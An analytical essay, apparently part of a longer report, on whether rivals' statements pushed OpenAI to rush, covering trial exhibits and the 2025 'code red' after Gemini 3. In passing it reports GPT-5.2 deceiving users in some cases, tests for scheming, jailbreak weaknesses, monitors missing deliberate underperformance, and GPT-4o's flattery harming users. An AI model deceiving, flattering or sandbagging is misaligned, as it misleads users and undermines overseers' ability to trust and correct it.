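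OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would share its research widely. While they were drafting the press release, Musk told Altman that its "whole point" was to attract talented people. Competitors read the release as a statement about how AI ought to be developed. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk, objecting to the way he, Altman and others were praising open-source AI in public, and called the approach "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, who answered that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Sutskever thought sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

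Hassabis had mistaken a recruiting message for a firm policy, when its writers privately held a more flexible view. Four months later, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Greg Brockman, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI private was wrong. Brockman planned to reassure them. In both cases a public statement worried a rival enough to make contact, but the exhibits do not show that Google or DeepMind changed its research or safety work.

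The documents that call for speed mostly cite something other than public statements. DeepMind's progress and Google's money alarmed Musk. In December 2016 he worried that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI, as a non-profit, lacked urgency. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI faced "certain failure relative to Google" without immediate and dramatic action, and by December he put its chance of mattering at zero unless it could raise billions of dollars a year.

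Musk and his circle also had private information. Altman offered him "mild Demis updates" by text in 2019, and Shivon Zilis, an adviser who later sat on OpenAI's board, passed on rumours about DeepMind's internal meetings. Executives with such sources have less need to rely on rivals' public statements. But Musk told Altman to "always overestimate competitors", and a leader who follows that rule will take even a doubtful boast seriously.

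Public criticism had a small effect on OpenAI in 2020. After Musk attacked OpenAI for licensing GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, Altman texted him to defend the deal and mentioned that OpenAI had just hired a full-time public relations specialist. OpenAI kept the deal, which Altman again defended on the grounds of resources, since he saw no way to compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars.

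The lawyers chose these documents to argue about OpenAI's structure and promises, not its reactions to rivals, and most predate ChatGPT. The lack of an email citing a rival's boast as a reason to cut tests therefore proves little. But the trial showed that internal evidence can include information about safety decisions. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The strongest evidence would be a document that gives a rival's statement as the reason for such a decision.

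### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

OpenAI's response to Google's Gemini 3 is the best-documented episode to which the five steps can be applied. Google released the model in November 2025, and it soon passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Altman told employees that Gemini 3 "could create economic headwinds" for OpenAI, according to Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*. On December 1 he sent them a memo declaring a "code red", the same term Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier, as Fortune (2025) noted. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

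Altman gave a different impression in public. At a lunch with journalists on December 8, he said OpenAI's real battle would be with Apple, because devices would determine how people use AI. He may well have believed this about the long run, but a competitor would have learned much more about OpenAI's immediate plans from the leaked memo.

#### What OpenAI brought forward

Customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release, so a working version existed before the memo. The dates alone suggest a rush, since the model came out ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the company had been building it "for many months". According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), she said the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model was coming out that week.

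This shows that OpenAI did not develop GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3 or the memo, but either may have led it to launch the model sooner. Tech Trenches says the model came out two to three weeks ahead of schedule, though OpenAI had not announced a date that would confirm this. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that a rival had hurried her company.

The change in priorities is more certain. Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed projects on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that he also wanted side projects such as the video generator Sora to pause for eight weeks. These changes mostly moved staff and computing power from one product to another.

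#### Whether safety suffered

Some employees asked for more time to make the model better, and executives overruled them, according to the Journal's account, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The account does not mention safety testing. "Better" could include safer, but the episode is weaker evidence than the complaints about GPT-4o, whose testers said the process had failed.

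OpenAI's safety report, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), came out on launch day. According to the report, OpenAI used largely the same safeguards as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including those for models that might help with biological weapons. Outside OpenAI, Irregular had tested the model for hacking skills, and Apollo Research had tested it for scheming against its developers. In trial use before the launch, the slower "Thinking" version deceived users in 1.6% of cases, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. The new models also did better in tests about suicide, mental health and emotional dependence.

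Some results were worse. The faster "Instant" version was worse than its predecessor at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and OpenAI said it would investigate part of the problem for future updates. With more time, OpenAI might have fixed this before release, although companies often release models with known faults even without time pressure. The report does not give the start date or length of testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the code red shortened it. An independent review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, found no major safety concerns, though one section is titled "Rush Job".

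OpenAI added another section to the report on April 24, 2026, 134 days after the launch. It covers how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking, notably when a model deliberately underperforms. This would have been useful to know in December, but the tests came from a paper published only that month, so the delay does not show that OpenAI skipped a test it would normally have run.

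The memo itself may have mattered more for safety than the launch date. Altman's top priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers users prefer. The Journal reported that heavy use of such data had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that some users became delusional or manic during long conversations. It also reported that some employees had warned beforehand that this use of data could make the model unsafe. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects, and the company said it balanced users' feedback with expert review. Testers already had GPT-5.2 before the memo, so its good results on mental health are weak evidence of how the new priority affected later models.

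#### How much was due to words

Altman wrote in his memo that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena", a ranking that Google led because voters preferred its model's answers. If Google had released Gemini 3 without comment, the votes would have been much the same and OpenAI would have had the same reason to respond. Boasting about a coming model would not have won Google any votes. None of the published accounts mentions a remark by a Google executive as a reason for the code red, so the product is enough to explain it.

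OpenAI could also respond with little extra effort, because its next model, GPT-5.2, was nearly ready. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro on an independent index of coding ability and scored slightly higher on a mathematics test. A rival has the most reason to pursue the leader when it is this close and can respond this easily.

Google's researchers said they had improved Gemini 3's pretraining, and this statement could have affected rivals separately from the model itself. It surprised people who thought companies had exhausted most of the gains from pretraining. A rival could learn from it that more pretraining research was worthwhile, which testing the finished model would not have revealed so clearly. OpenAI said it had improved pretraining for GPT-5.2 too, but it must have done that work before Google's statement. In August 2026 Altman told TIME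 that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", as ThePrint reported. He did not say when OpenAI had realised this, or whether Google's statement had anything to do with it.
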